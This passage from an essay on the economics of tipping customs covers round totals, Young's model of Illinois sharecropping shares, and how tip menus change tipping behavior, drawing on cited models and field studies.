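But real bills vary, so the same round total can include different tips. Suppose bills are spread evenly from $40.00 to $44.99, and diners regard $8 as the normal tip for every bill. Those with bills below $40.75 do best by leaving a total of $45, and the rest do best by leaving $50. Their tips range from $4.26 to $9.25 and average $6.75, the same amount each would leave without rounding. If that average becomes the new expected tip, the decline continues as before.

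Round totals help a tipping custom last only when people expect a particular total for a particular bill, as they might for a fixed-price lunch. Round tips can last even when bills vary. If diners consider only tips of $5, $10 and $15, and they expect $10, everyone can keep leaving $10 as bills change.

### Farm shares in Illinois

Custom has kept the shares in some farm leases at a few simple values. Young and Burke studied contracts on several thousand Illinois farms where the landowner and tenant divide the proceeds of each harvest. More than 98 percent of the contracts gave the tenant one-half, three-fifths or two-thirds. One-half was customary in the north of the state, and the two larger shares in the south. In one northern county nearly every contract was an even split, although the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst.

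In Young's model of sharecropping contracts, a landlord gains from each neighboring farm that uses exactly the same share. Suppose a harvest is worth $100, the landlord gains $1 for each neighbor whose contract matches, and four neighbors give tenants 50 percent. Cutting the tenant's share from 50 to 48 percent then brings in $2 but loses the $4 gained from matching. In Azar's model, by contrast, a diner who tips slightly below the norm hardly notices the difference. A custom therefore holds far better when people gain from matching it exactly than when they only want to be near it.

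People's taste for simple fractions could explain why the shares are round, but not why farms with nearly the same soil often use different shares in different regions. Tenants on good land earn more, but apparently not because they are better tenants, since they don't produce more than the soil predicts. The comparison with tipping is limited because a landlord and tenant sign a contract that states the fraction, while the expected tip is usually an unwritten range.

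A number can also persist because people use it as a convenient guide. Young gives the example of retirement at 65 in the United States. In the early 1960s, a change in the law made expected benefits about the same for anyone who retired between 62 and 65, but retirements spiked at 65 until well into the 1990s. Some people may have wanted to retire with their friends, but others probably took 65 to be the normal age. Diners could keep a customary percentage or a round total going in the same way.

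### What tip menus change

A custom is hard to change while each person expects everyone else to keep it. Young describes how Chinese reformers ended foot binding, which imperial edicts had repeatedly failed to stop. They persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted for centuries, but it almost disappeared within a generation because the families' expectations changed at the same time.

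A tip menu can change many people's expectations at once because every customer sees the same suggestions. But suggested percentages rarely produce round totals. A diner who taps 18 percent on a $42.30 bill pays $49.91, which adds no precedent for rounding up to $50.00.

A tip menu also limits tips to fixed steps, which are chosen by whoever sets up the screen. Suppose the buttons are 15, 18 and 20 percent, and customers consider no other amount except leaving no tip. On a $42.30 bill where people expect 18 percent, a diner who drops to 15 percent saves $1.27 and feels 64 cents' worth of discomfort. Once 15 percent is the custom, leaving nothing would save $6.35 but cause $16.10 worth of discomfort, so tips fall no further. On a $6 coffee, 15 percent is 90 cents, and skipping it causes 32 cents' worth of discomfort. If people feel the same about a missing dollar in both places, a menu can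 sustain tipping at dinner but not at the coffee counter.

AlKhazraji and Tolpa prove something similar for a more general model. A customer whose preferred tip lies between two buttons will choose one of them, and a customer who would have tipped less than the lowest button has to choose between that button and nothing. For example, if four customers would freely tip 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, and each picks the nearest option on a menu of 0, 15, 20 and 25 percent, they will tip 0, 15, 15 and 20 percent.

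| | Free choice | From the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who tip | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average among those who tip | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Average among all four | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Fewer people tip, but the tips are larger. In this example the average across all customers stays the same, so the expected tip would too, but in general it could rise or fall. The model applies most directly to screens with no button for a custom amount. With such a button, a customer who wants to leave 5 percent still can, although it takes more effort.

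Haggag and Paci (2014), cited by AlKhazraji and Tolpa, used records of more than 13 million New York taxi rides and found that suggested tips had a large effect on what passengers left. Higher suggestions could also increase the share of passengers who left no tip by card. In a field experiment with 94,571 orders on a laundry app, Alexander, Boone and Lynn (2021) varied the suggested tips at random. The suggestions changed how much customers tipped but had little effect on their satisfaction or on whether they came back. A business may therefore lose few customers by raising its suggestions, which gives it a reason to keep raising them.

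Michael Lynn's 2025 research, which AlKhazraji and Tolpa also cite, found the same two changes in American restaurants during the Covid years. Tipping became less frequent, but the tips grew larger. Tip menus may have contributed, since restaurants were moving toward contactless payment and ordering by app. But customers were also ordering more carryout and delivery, and some may have wanted to help workers through the pandemic. We can't separate these causes using the national pattern, whereas the laundry experiment could isolate the effect of the suggestions.

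Over the past century, the recommended American tip seems to have jumped from one round percentage to the next, as Young's model predicts. But writers of etiquette books and guides prefer to recommend round percentages, so diners could have moved gradually through 12, 13 and 14 percent while the recommended figure stayed at 10 and then changed to 15.
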